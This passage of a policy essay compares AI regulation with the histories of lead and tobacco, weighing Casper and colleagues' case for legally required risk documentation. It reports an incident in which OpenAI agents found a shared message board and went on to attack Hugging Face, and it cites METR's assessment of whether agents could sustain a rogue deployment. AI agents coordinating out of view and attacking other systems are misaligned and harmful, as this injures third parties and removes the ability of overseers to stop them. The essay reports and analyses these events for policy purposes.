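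The two groups agree more than this suggests. The 17 researchers also supported registration, incident reporting and monitoring, though they did not specify what regulators should do. The groups mainly disagree about whether the law should compel developers to provide information. Casper and colleagues point out that companies have a legal motive not to record dangers, since lawyers advise them that internal warnings can be used against them in court. British American Tobacco's lawyers gave similar advice. A legal duty to document risks would counteract that motive.

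Casper and colleagues are less convincing about the burden on developers. They are probably right that the downside of registering a few models unnecessarily is "practically negligible", but an independent assessment takes much more work. Apollo's pilot takes six people four months and covers one kind of risk at one company. Developers also object that information gathered now could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if people concluded from the information that stricter rules were needed.

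Lead's history supports process rules better than tobacco's does, because the evidence against cigarettes already existed. In 1926 the government could have let Ethyl keep selling its additive but required regular measurements of lead in the public's blood. Those measurements would have given the Surgeon General's committee the information it regretted not having in 1959.

### How quickly failures appear

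AI failures have so far come to light much faster than the harms of lead did. The OpenAI agents found their shared message board on 8 July 2026 and were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, and the outside investigators published theirs five weeks later. The victim was a technology company that could detect an intrusion, and the incident embarrassed the developer. Similar conditions in the lead industry made Kehoe's advice about the safety of factory workers much better than his advice about the public.

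OpenAI still knew before anyone else. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the signs appeared weeks before the attack. That delay is short compared with four decades, but it was long enough for the problem to reach another company.

Some failures would be less conspicuous. Casper and colleagues note that developers can train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but it may still associate different groups of people with different words and ideas. This kind of harm is spread thinly over many people, like the loss of a few IQ points from lead, and no victim would be able to report it.

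A more serious exception would be a failure that only more capable systems can produce, which researchers could not observe in any experiment on current models. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the Hugging Face investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal opinion, and a series of small failures could equally well give people time to prepare. Whether more warnings come before a serious failure depends partly on whether agents remain easy to stop. METR judged in early 2026 that agents could not yet make a rogue deployment highly robust, but it expected this to change substantially within months. It tentatively plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026 and will again need the companies' cooperation.
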